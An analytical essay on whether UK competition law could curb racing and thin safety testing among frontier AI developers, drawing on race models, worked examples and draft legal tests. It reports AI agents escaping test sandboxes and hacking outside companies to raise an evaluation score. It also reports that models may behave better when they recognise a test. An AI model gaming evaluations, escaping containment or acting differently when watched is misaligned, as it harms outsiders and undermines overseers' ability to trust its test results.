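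Remedies also worked better when someone had both the motive and the means to insist on compliance. A gas supplier that wants a new customer will demand the customer's tank, and a bus company will complain if a rival shuts it out of a station. Nobody was in a similar position to demand a better warranty website. In audit, the shareholders who would gain most from a tougher auditor did not run the tender.

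Finally, the market had to stay roughly the same long enough for the remedy to work. Airports and gas tanks last for decades, so an order that took years to arrive could still be useful. Other kinds of credit were already replacing store cards while lenders were still printing the notices. Where a specialist regulator could write and update its own rules, as the FCA did with payday loans, those rules tended to overtake the competition authority's order.

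## Are racing and weak evaluation failures of competition?

All the national laws on market investigations require a problem with competition, so an authority that wanted to make frontier AI safer would have to find one. People who say that competition makes AI dangerous often run together three different problems:

- buyers cannot judge how safe a model is
- an unsafe model can harm outsiders as well as buyers
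- each developer fears losing to a faster rival

Only the buyers' ignorance is clearly a case of weak competition. Similarly, audit firms had little reason to compete on thoroughness because shareholders could not judge it. Harm to outsiders does not depend on the number of competitors, since a factory with no rivals can still pollute a river. Fear of losing to a rival is usually a sign that competition is working, and the BAA break-up was meant to create that fear.

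Any of these problems can lead to weak evaluation, so an authority that found developers testing too little would still have to find out why.

### Two developers and a test

An example with invented numbers helps to tell the problems apart. Two developers are about to release similar models, and each can evaluate its model fully or skip the evaluation and release sooner. The table shows one developer's profit, which depends on what both of them do:

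| | Its rival evaluates | Its rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| It evaluates | 8 | 4 |
| It skips | 11 | 6 |

Each skipped evaluation also adds 10 of expected harm to outsiders, which neither developer pays for.

A developer earns more by skipping evaluation, whatever its rival does. It earns 11 instead of 8 if the rival evaluates, and 6 instead of 4 if the rival skips. Skipping is therefore the dominant strategy, so both developers skip and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 8 if both had evaluated. Outsiders face 20 of expected harm.

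This case separates racing from harm to outsiders. The developers would welcome a rule that made them both evaluate, even if they cared nothing about outsiders. Without such a rule, they would have the same problem even if outsiders faced no harm.

Now suppose that buyers can see whether a developer has evaluated its model, and that they value evaluation. A developer that skips alone loses 5 in profit to its rival, so it earns 6 instead of 11, and the careful rival earns 9 instead of 4. Evaluating now dominates, because a developer that evaluates earns 8 instead of 6 if its rival evaluates and 9 instead of 6 if its rival skips. This variant isolates the effect of the buyers' ignorance. The developers are still rivals, but they now compete on safety as well as speed. Buyers have to care enough for this to work, because skipping would still dominate if only 1 in profit moved to the careful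 developer.

In the other variant, buyers again cannot see safety, but each developer earns 9 when both skip. Skipping still dominates, but the developers now prefer both skipping to both evaluating, which earns them 8 each. They would not agree to evaluate even if the law allowed such an agreement, and a merged company would skip too. This variant isolates the harm to outsiders, who still face 20 of expected harm so that the developers can earn an extra 2 between them. One solution is to make each developer pay for the harm it causes. Evaluating would dominate if each had to pay for more than half of that harm.

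The variant with informed buyers suggests how an authority could connect racing to weak competition. It could argue that developers compete fiercely on qualities buyers can see, such as speed and ability, and hardly at all on the rest. In that case, the race results partly from buyers' ignorance. The argument fails for dangers that buyers know about but do not bear. Whether an authority could rely on it under any statute is a separate question.

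### How markets usually pay for safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI, compares AI companies with makers of ordinary products. A car maker fits good brakes because buyers avoid dangerous cars, injured people sue, and regulators set standards. AI companies have the same incentives, but the paper argues that theirs are weaker.

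Buyers cannot inspect a complex AI model, and even specialists struggle to explain its decisions. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor way for buyers to judge them if an accident might be catastrophic. Developers may also misjudge their own models, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on precautions.

Lawsuits work badly if the harm is too diffuse to trace to one company, or too large for the company to pay. Suppose a developer worth £50 billion could cause £500 billion of damage. It can lose at most £50 billion, so it has a financial reason to treat the danger as a tenth of its real size. Little regulation was aimed at AI in 2019, but the EU AI Act has since changed that in Europe.

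Competition makes matters worse because time is more valuable to a company with a rival. But it does not always cause a race to the bottom on safety. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and they generally avoid such a race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear more of the cost of a dangerous product. On this view, an industry races to the bottom on safety only if these pressures are weak and being first is very valuable. They accept that being first may not be so valuable in AI, because companies that arrive later can often learn from the leader's mistakes.

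They also compare the race with a price war. In both, each company acts in its own interest and all of them end up worse off. Price wars are desirable under competition law because buyers gain what the companies lose. In a race on safety, buyers and outsiders may lose along with the developers. Harm to the competitors is therefore a weak reason to call racing a failure of competition, and the effects on buyers and outsiders matter more.

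### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

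Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, d, raises its chance of winning by d/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But if there are n teams, it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added d to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If this formula gives 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety.

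Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. If µ is 2 and e is 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams make the race more dangerous, and so does more information. Both results depend on strong assumptions: the winner takes everything, the race has an end, and the team with the highest score always wins. The model also leaves out buyers who prefer careful teams and lawsuits against careless ones. It therefore describes racing on its own, without uninformed buyers or a separate group of outsiders.

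### More rivals

Extra teams raise the risk because a careful team is less likely to win against more rivals, so it gives up less by gambling. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams gamble in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

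Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result by dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Each firm then spends a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects winning to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

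*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the speed of frontier AI development comes from rivalry. In its model, three developers progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer ruins all three.

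Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the total danger before a developer would accept it. A rule that bound all three and served their joint interest would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%. A racing developer would require Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where:

- N is the number of developers, here 3
- r is their monthly discount rate, a measure of impatience, at 0.25%
- κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, at 7.5%
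- π is the prize's share of the industry's value, at one half

The result is about 8.3%, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize, 0.5 from each developer counting only a third of the danger it adds, and the rest from impatience. The racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, whereas under the common rule they would take 69 months with a 6% chance.

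These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario, assumed how fast the developers race, and fitted the contest to that speed, so the model is not evidence that real developers are racing. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead, rivalry explains less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of dividing up that gap. The common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and does not count harm to people outside the industry, so it could still allow a pace that is too fast for them.

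The required reduction is 5.0% with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many developers there are. If each new developer adds its own danger, each developer may do less research as the number grows, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

In all these models, a remedy like the BAA break-up would usually make things worse. But the models omit buyers' ability to choose a safer product, which is the main way more competitors could help. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can even make developers too slow to release. If laboratory testing reveals little and rival AI systems share the same weaknesses, each developer may wait for the other to release first and learn from what goes wrong. Choi and colleagues note that several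 competition authorities, including the CMA, have published reports on AI models, but that none has systematically examined how competition affects safety.

The models also differ on what one careful developer can achieve. According to UChicago Harris' account of work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if a firm can credibly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's calculation, when one of the three firms slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals respond only partly, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction it would get if the rule bound everyone.

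### More information

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leading team that knows it is only slightly ahead must take risks to keep its lead. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, loosen the assumption that the highest score always wins by letting luck play a part in a race between states for a military technology. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they cut their precautions if they are close and compete less if they are far apart. Public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead almost guarantees winning.

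Information is more helpful if developers can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate. When the leader exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, the leader pauses until the safe level catches up, and at intermediate levels of risk either outcome can occur. Firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace if they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

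In Fudenberg and Koh's model, transparency helps developers to hold back. The two petrol stations keep their prices up by much the same mechanism, and the cement remedy was meant to disrupt it by making the market less transparent. An authority that applied that remedy to AI could therefore speed up the race.

In that model, danger also counts only if it threatens the firms' own profits. An AI system that is very dangerous to the public but not to its developer would count as low-risk, and the firms would race.

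All of this concerns what rivals know about each other's capabilities, but in the worked example, buyers' knowledge of safety stops the race. Publishing test results could add to either kind of knowledge, depending on whether the results show how safe a model is or how far ahead its developer is.

### Is the race real?

Some of the best evidence comes from the developers' own staff. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In its endorsement, OpenAI said it expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier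 Lab Employee Open Letter*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of other American AI companies soon voiced support.

Companies that ask for a common limit but do not slow down alone are behaving like the developers in the first version of the worked example. Each developer would prefer that both evaluate, but neither wants to be the only one. If companies earned more when they all skipped evaluation, they would have no commercial reason to ask for a limit. Bueno de Mesquita similarly told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to keep up with rivals.

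Some support for the statement may be self-interested, because a limit on development could protect today's leaders from newcomers, a criticism that Fudenberg and Koh mention. The statement is also about a slowdown that might become necessary later, so signing it was not an admission of having cut a test short.

Developers do sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach in July had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a serious enough shock can outweigh the fear of falling behind, at least for a time.

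Changes to safety commitments might be better evidence than opinions, because they are decisions. Frontier Voices' *Competition*, a secondary source, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the core pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on when it may train and release more capable models. This is consistent with racing, but a company may also drop a promise that proved unworkable. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence of how well these work in the long term.

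The most direct evidence would be a record of how long each developer tested successive models, and whether it tested for less time when a rival was about to release a model. No consistent public record seems to exist. Even a clear fall in testing time would be ambiguous, because AI systems now run many tests that people used to run by hand. An authority with the power to demand documents could compare planned testing schedules with actual ones, which outside researchers cannot do.

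Laboratory experiments can show how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even when it carried a high risk to themselves. Those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead, and once both had chosen it, they tended to continue. But the experiment gave unsafe development an advantage in speed and payoff, and whether it has that advantage in the real market is disputed.

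There is good evidence that developers feel pressure to keep up with each other, but much less evidence that this pressure has made them cut their evaluations.

The pressure also depends on how much a lead is worth. Choi and colleagues expect early developers to keep an advantage because those developers collect user data, can use their own models to write software, and have customers who find it hard to switch. But an article on the legal website Lawfare argues that AI knowledge leaks quickly to competitors and that AI products have few of the network effects that let an early leader stay dominant. The disagreement matters a great deal in Gan's model. When arriving early improves the odds of winning by only half as much, the share of computing power that developers put into making models more capable falls from 50% to 8%.

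### When the testing itself did harm

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios, the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's later assessment covered four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected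 it to the internet.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These are clear cases of harm to outsiders. Hugging Face and Modal Labs had not agreed to be targets in OpenAI's test, and they would have been no safer if OpenAI's customers had known more about its models. The incidents do not prove that developers are racing, because a developer with no rivals could also have misconfigured a test.

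They also complicate the worked example, in which evaluating a model harms nobody. To find out whether a model can do dangerous things, a developer has to let it try, which is dangerous if the model can escape the test environment. An authority that ordered more evaluation could increase this risk unless it also set standards for that environment.

These cases were easy in one respect, though, because the victims were organisations that could identify the intruder, complain and perhaps sue. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image may never learn which model produced it.

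### The case that markets reward safety

Contrary to the usual complaint about racing, Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models has given developers a strong incentive to build better tools for alignment, which means making models behave as intended. One such tool, Petri, puts a model through realistic situations to try to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour, and another model scores the result. Scores for bad behaviour fell sharply during 2025 even as models became more capable.

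This is evidence that competition does not always come at the expense of safety. An untrustworthy model is hard to sell, so some safety work makes a product better. But models increasingly recognise tests, so scores may have improved partly because models behave better when they are being tested. Rinehart also accepts that the trend may not continue as models become more powerful.

Reputation can discourage cutting corners if customers are likely to find out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a developer that ignores safety may be found out and then earn nothing. In the first version of the worked example, a chance of discovery above one in three would make evaluating the better choice whatever the rival does, even if a careful rival gained no customers from the scandal. A test that a developer quietly leaves out is probably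 much less likely to be discovered than a break-in at another company.

Liability can make developers pay for harm that buyers do not care about. Choi and colleagues calculate how much liability a developer without rivals should face. If a safe model would earn the developer 10 and give its customers benefits worth another 20, the developer receives a third of the total benefit. Its incentives match society's if it also pays for a third of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would be too cautious. If there is a rival, even the right level of liability may not be enough, because the reward for being first can still lead both developers to release too early.

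The case is strongest for business customers, who will pay more for a safer model if accidents cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* uses the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Even when customers will pay for safety, the developer may invest too little, because it has to bargain over the price and receives only part of the gain. Suppose extra safety work would cost £6 million and save ten agencies £1 million each. A developer that could capture only half of the £10 million saving would not do the work, because it would receive £5 million.

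That model excludes catastrophic risks by design. A travel agency has little reason to pay for tests of whether the AI model behind its chatbot could help a stranger make a pathogen.

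## Which legal tests could reach harm to outsiders?

British law does not let the CMA order a remedy just to protect people who have bought nothing from a developer. The table shows how far the present test probably reaches, compared with some wider alternatives. Nobody has yet enacted the last alternative.

| Test | Buyers' ignorance of safety | Harm to outsiders | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse effect on competition | yes | no | only if buyers' ignorance drives it |
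| Adverse effect on consumers (proposed) | yes | only if they suffer as consumers | if it harms users |
| Minister's public interest power | yes | national security, if there is also a competition case | national security, if there is also a competition case |
| Iceland's public interest wording | yes | perhaps, through an effect on competition | perhaps |
| A new safety test | if the harm is serious | yes | yes |

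### Safety as a kind of quality

The Enterprise Act lists lower quality among the harms that a remedy can address, and safety is part of the quality of many products. For example, a law firm that puts its clients' files into an AI model wants a model that will not leak them. If the firm cannot tell which models are secure, developers cannot win more of its business by spending more on security. They will then compete on what the firm can see, such as price and speed, and hardly at all on security.

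This argument fits the wording of the Act fairly well. The developers' failure to publish comparable test results would be the feature of the market. The CMA would argue that this failure distorts competition and that customers get lower quality as a result.

Competition authorities have accepted similar reasoning before. In its audit investigation, the Competition Commission treated companies' difficulty in judging an audit in advance as an obstacle to competition. More recently, Cardell said that patients often cannot put competitive pressure on private dental practices.

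The CMA would find it harder to show that buyers would reward safety if they could see it. It could look at customers with the staff to test models themselves, such as large banks. If the banks pay more for safer models and smaller firms do not, a likely explanation is that the smaller firms cannot tell which models are safer, although banks also face stricter rules than most businesses, which could explain the difference too. If the banks buy the fastest model regardless of safety, customers may already know enough about safety and not care.

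The CMA would also have to explain why it needed a market investigation. When Meta launched Muse, the CMA pointed out that consumer law forbids businesses from omitting key information about a product. A developer that hides a known danger from household users may already be breaking that rule. The case for a market investigation is stronger when the buyers are businesses, because consumer law protects them much less.

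### Where that argument stops

Suppose a developer can test whether a model leaks files, whether its legal advice is sound, and whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen. A law firm buying the model would pay for the first two tests. The pathogen test does not benefit the firm and may lead to a worse product, because a model that refuses dangerous questions about viruses will probably refuse some harmless ones too. The CMA would therefore struggle to justify the pathogen test as a remedy for low quality, even though it could protect far more people than the other two.

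Outsiders might still benefit from tests that the CMA ordered to protect customers. A model that criminals cannot easily hijack is better for its users and for anyone the criminals would have attacked. But the CMA could not count the benefit to outsiders when deciding how much testing to order. If a test cost £5 million, saved customers £4 million and saved outsiders £50 million, it would be well worth the money for society, but under the Act its cost would exceed its benefit.

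The Act counts harm to customers in other markets. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a bank's app, the bank's customers would get a worse service. But the harm would have to result from weak competition, so the CMA would need to show that developers' failure to compete on security had made the attack possible. A developer could reply that the criminals would have used another model.

Racing does not fit the present test well either, because strong rivalry is not a restriction of competition. The most useful word in the Act is "distorts". If developers compete on speed because buyers cannot judge safety, their competition is arguably distorted, and the CMA could try to slow the race by informing buyers. But some developers may be racing for other reasons, such as to be first to build an AI that can do AI research, and informing buyers would do little to slow them.

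The CMA could not easily slow the race directly. An order to wait three months before every release would delay new models, and less innovation is one of the four harms to customers that the Act is meant to prevent.

### The proposed consumer test

The adverse effect on consumers test would make it easier to act against racing. According to *Market Studies and market investigation references*, the CMA already looks for "effects adverse to the interests of consumers" in a market study. In January 2026 the government proposed letting the CMA impose remedies on the same basis.

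The CMA recommended such a change in February 2019, but the government left it out of its 2021 consultation, according to the CMA's *Reforming Competition and Consumer Policy* (2021).

The CMA's *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, its response to the 2026 proposals, argues that a market can be failing even when "competition functions effectively but outcomes for consumers are poor". Its examples include higher prices for loyal customers, in-app purchases sold to children, and payday loans that borrowers roll over into new ones. None concerns safety, but the description fits a race between AI developers well.

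The developer that planned eight weeks of testing shipped after three because a rival was about to launch. Under the present test, the CMA would have to argue that this was somehow a sign of weak competition. Under the consumer test, it would not matter whether competition was too weak or too strong. The CMA would only have to show that the rush had harmed users or might harm them, for example by making the model more likely to give them dangerous medical advice.

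The new test would do less for outsiders. It does not specify what consumers must have bought or from whom, so customers of the bank with the broken app might qualify without proof of weak competition. But someone who catches a disease that a criminal made with an AI model's help has not been harmed as a consumer. Although nearly everyone is a consumer, a court would probably not read the test as covering every kind of harm, because Parliament would then have had little reason to refer to consumers.

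The proposed test might be narrower than the present one in one respect, because it refers to consumers, while the Act's list of harms refers to customers, who can be businesses. If the new law did not treat businesses such as law firms as consumers, it could exclude many of the customers who pay for frontier AI.

### Who opposes it, and where the bill stands

Cleary Gottlieb calls the consumer test an "unwarranted expansion" of the CMA's power to impose remedies. As a compromise, it suggests letting the CMA open a review on consumer grounds but use its Schedule 8 powers only after finding an adverse effect on competition. For AI, this would remove most of the new test's benefit, because the CMA could investigate rushed testing that might harm users but could not order anything unless it also found a competition problem.

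CCIA (2026), a trade body for technology companies, answered "Not sure" when the government asked whether there should be a single test. It noted that the CMA must currently establish an adverse effect on competition before using its more intrusive powers. Freshfields objects that the consumer test is subjective, and worries about combining it with other reforms that could give politicians more influence over the CMA.

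Some respondents were more supportive. The consumer group Which? saw clearer benefits in the proposals on markets than in other parts of the package, but it wanted to know how the government would handle the risks of replacing two stages of review with one.

The CMA replies that the new test need not depart significantly from the present regime. The standards of proof would stay the same, and Parliament could require every remedy by law to be proportionate. This is only partly reassuring, because what has to be proved could become easier to show even under the same standard. The two tests will usually lead to the same result in a market where weak competition causes the harm, but they might not in frontier AI, where competition may be fierce. The law firms are therefore right that the change would matter.

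According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the choice between the consumer test and the competition test was still open when the government announced the Competition Reform Bill on 13 May 2026.

Andy Burnham has since become prime minister. Macfarlanes' *The likely implications for UK competition policy of Andy Burnham's premiership*, written as he took office in the summer, still described the changes to market investigations as planned. Menon (2026), in *Burnham sticks with Starmer-era approach to UK competition policy*, saw more continuity than change by early September. Burnham had brought back Jonathan Reynolds as business minister, and Reynolds had kept the government's instruction to the CMA to support growth.

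On 30 October the UK government was still analysing responses to its consultation and had not published a reply. The bill does not appear to have reached Parliament by early December. The government has therefore neither confirmed nor dropped the consumer test, and the CMA must still find an adverse effect on competition before it can order a remedy.

### The minister's public interest power

Ministers can already raise concerns other than competition in a market investigation. Under section 139 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the Secretary of State can send the CMA an intervention notice if a public interest ground may be relevant to a market that the CMA is studying or proposes to refer. The Act lists only one such ground, the interests of national security, in its section *Specified considerations*.

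That one ground covers many of the worst dangers of frontier AI. A minister could plausibly invoke it for a model that helps people make biological weapons or attack the electricity grid. The ground probably does not cover fraud against pensioners or fake intimate images, even if AI makes them very common.

A minister who wanted to cover those harms could add a ground, such as public safety, and would not have to wait for Parliament before using it. The process works like this:

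1. The minister sends the CMA a notice that names the new ground and sets out a timetable for adding it to the Act.
2. The minister makes an order that adds the ground. The order can apply to cases that are already under way.
3. Parliament votes on the order.
4. If Parliament has not approved the ground within 24 weeks of the notice, the notice lapses, unless it also relies on an established ground or the minister has already referred the market for investigation.

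A notice sent on 1 March could therefore lapse on 16 August. If the CMA had decided by then that the market needed an investigation, it would have to open an ordinary one, without the safety ground.

The minister cannot send a public interest notice until the CMA has opened a market study or begun consulting on a reference. The CMA could easily justify a study of AI testing, because a study needs only a possible harm to consumers. But a reference requires reasonable grounds to suspect an effect on competition. A public interest notice does not appear to remove that condition, so the minister could raise national security only as an addition to a competition case.

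The combination could still be useful. Suppose the CMA suspected that developers hardly compete on safety because buyers cannot judge it, and suppose some of the models could also help people make weapons. The CMA could base the reference on the buyers' ignorance. The Secretary of State could intervene because of the weapons risk and make the order at the end of the case. This is probably the widest route in the present law, but it depends on the CMA being willing to open the case and the Secretary of State being willing to intervene.

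Ministers have shown interest in the equivalent power over mergers. In June 2026 Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, was considering a public interest notice on the merger of Paramount and Warner Brothers, according to Macfarlanes. But a government that wants the CMA to encourage investment may be more reluctant to intervene against AI developers.

### Iceland's wording

Iceland's act covers circumstances or conduct that "prevent, limit or affect competition to the detriment of the public interest", in the translation that Copenhagen Economics used. "Affect" is broader than "prevent" or "limit" because it can include making competition fiercer. A lawyer could argue that the huge prize for being first in AI affects competition between developers, and that the public suffers when they cut their testing to win it.

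If that reading is right, Iceland's authority could address racing between developers and count the harm to outsiders. It still could not act against a developer that tested too little but had no rivals, unless it found some other effect on competition.

One verb in a machine translation is weak support for this argument, and Iceland's fuel case provides no guidance on safety. An Icelandic court might well read "affect" as just "weaken in some other way", as most competition lawyers would.

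Before 2002, the British authority would not have needed such an argument, because the public interest test let it consider anything it thought relevant.

### What a safety test would have to say

Parliament could avoid these difficulties by writing a new test. In plain words, it might say:

> The authority may make an order if it finds it more likely than not that features of the frontier AI market contribute materially to developers taking less care than they would if they bore all the harm themselves, and that this creates a real risk of death, serious injury or very large losses to people in the UK, whether or not they are customers.

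The legal test applies only when a feature of the market causes the harm. That may be the case when several developers cut their safety testing whenever a rival is about to launch, but not when one careless engineer forgets to run a safety test, which is a matter for the developer's managers or its regulator. Without this condition, the authority could use the legal test against any dangerous AI product, whatever made it dangerous.

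The draft counts harm to outsiders but sets a high threshold for its severity. A chatbot that gives rude answers would fall well below that threshold, as would most of the problems the CMA wants to tackle with the consumer test, such as unfair prices for loyal customers. The safety test would therefore have to supplement the other tests rather than replace them.

The standard of proof needs careful wording because the worst harms may never have happened. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a model causes a disaster costing £10 billion, which is an expected harm of £200 million a year. An authority would have to prove that this 2% risk probably exists, since it could not prove that the disaster will probably happen next year.

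Even that may be very difficult, because one expert might put the chance at 2% and another at 0.02%, with no past disasters to show who is closer. The authority could more easily defend findings about facts it can check, such as whether a model gave novices meaningful help with a dangerous task, and whether the developer released it without running a test that would have revealed this.

The government has proposed stronger powers for the CMA to investigate algorithms. The CMA wants these powers to extend beyond algorithms, as its existing powers to require information and tests in digital markets already do. An authority with such powers could require a developer to run the test it skipped.

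To prove causation, the authority must show that the market led developers to take less care, and that taking less care made serious harm more likely. For the first step, the draft requires only that the market contributed materially, because developers usually have several reasons for what they do. Under the draft, the contribution must come from the market rather than from any one developer, because each developer could otherwise argue that the race would have gone on without it. Firms could make a similar argument under the contribution test that Germany abolished in April.

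### A developer that cuts its testing short

Under this test, one developer releasing a model after three weeks of testing instead of eight would not be enough. The authority would have to find the same pattern at other developers or in several generations of models, and then connect it to the market. Internal messages about a rival's launch date would help, as would a comparison with releases when no rival was close. If developers test for eight weeks when they are comfortably ahead and three weeks when they are not, they are probably responding to competition.

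The developer's best defence would be that it had taken at least as much care, because automated tests had done eight weeks of work in three weeks. The authority would need to know which tests the developer had dropped and what they would have found.

Suppose two models in every hundred have a dangerous flaw, and a full evaluation finds both while a shortened one finds only one. Cutting the evaluation short then adds one percentage point to the chance of releasing a dangerous model. Whether that is a "real risk" of large-scale harm depends on the flaw. One percentage point is a great deal if the model might help someone start an epidemic, but it is probably too small for this test if the model might crash a few company websites.

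So the safety test could cover this case, while the competition test probably could not unless buyers' ignorance caused the rush. But applying the safety test would require detailed technical evidence that competition authorities do not normally collect.

### An open-weight model with no commercial customer

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. A non-profit laboratory that neither has nor wants paying customers could release such a model for free. Criminals could then download it, remove its safeguards and use it to attack hospitals.

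The competition test would probably count against restricting the model, because a free model gives people more choice and puts pressure on the prices of paid ones, so restricting it would probably weaken competition. The consumer test might protect people who download the model and are harmed, but not the hospitals' patients, who did not download it. A minister might see a threat to national security, but would still need a competition case in which to raise it.

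The draft safety test covers the harm whether or not the patients are customers. The problem is showing that a feature of the market caused it. The laboratory may have released the model to help researchers, to build its reputation, or because it believes that everyone should have access to powerful AI. None of these motives comes from the market. If the laboratory tested too little because it would not have to pay for the damage, that might count as a feature of the market, but only if a free release by a non-profit is part of a market.

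A company's free release of a model would be easier to fit within the test, because the company can be racing a rival even if it never sells the model. For example, it might publish the model's weights to take customers from a rival that charges for access, and hurry the release because the rival is about to launch something better.

Parliament could solve the problem by dropping the condition about features of the market. The authority could then act against any frontier model that posed a real risk of serious harm, whatever its developer's motives. But this would effectively replace the market investigation with a safety law enforced by a competition authority.

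### Would this make the CMA a general regulator?

Critics can extend this objection beyond AI. Many lawful industries, including cars, alcohol and coal, harm outsiders because their customers do not pay the full cost. If that justifies a no-fault order against AI developers, it would seem to justify letting the CMA set speed limits too. The CMA's economists and lawyers would be deciding how many deaths to accept in exchange for a new technology, a question that voters expect politicians to answer.

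Freshfields' warning about the consumer test applies even more strongly here. If officials cannot rely on evidence about prices and market shares, they may rely on whatever worries the public or the government at the time. Developers would also struggle to know in advance how much testing was enough, because that would depend on a finding the authority had not yet made.

The best reply is that Parliament can limit the test. The draft applies only to frontier AI, and only to very serious harm that the market helps cause. The CMA knows little about pathogens, but it knows how companies respond to each other, which it would need to know to stop a race. It could leave the technical judgements to the AI Security Institute, which already tests models. Parliament could set the level of acceptable risk itself, so that unelected officials would not have to.

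These limits answer the comparison with speed limits fairly well, but they also remove much of the reason for using a competition authority. Once Parliament has decided which models the law covers, which harms count and how much risk is acceptable, and another body has done the testing, the CMA only has to show that the market contributed to the danger. That finding matters in a race between companies, where an order has to change how they respond to each other, but it adds little for the hospital's patients, who need protection whether or not the developer had a rival.

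## Which remedies could change developers' incentives?

An authority whose legal test covered AI safety would still need an order that gave all developers at once more reason to test carefully or less reason to release carelessly. Five remedies might do this, and most resemble something authorities have tried in ordinary markets.

### Publishing comparable test results

Developers publish some test results, but they largely choose their own tests, so buyers struggle to compare models. An order could require every developer to run the same tests under the same conditions and publish the results on the day of release. For example, a law firm might want to know how often a model leaks a confidential file or obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

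Publishing test results would better inform buyers, but it would do little to protect people who don't buy the models or to reduce racing between developers that isn't caused by buyers' ignorance. The results should describe how well a model's safeguards work rather than how capable the model is, because capability scores would show rivals how far ahead its developer was.

Developers could evade the order by running a test repeatedly and publishing the best result. Suppose a test consists of 100 attempts to make a model leak a file, and the model fails 5% of the time. In a single run, it has about a 12% chance of failing at most twice, which would make it look much safer than it is. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one such result is about 72%. A developer could also submit a specially tuned version. In 2025 Meta entered a popular public ranking with a version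 of its Llama 4 model that was different from the one it had released. An authority could prevent both by running the tests itself on the model that customers use.

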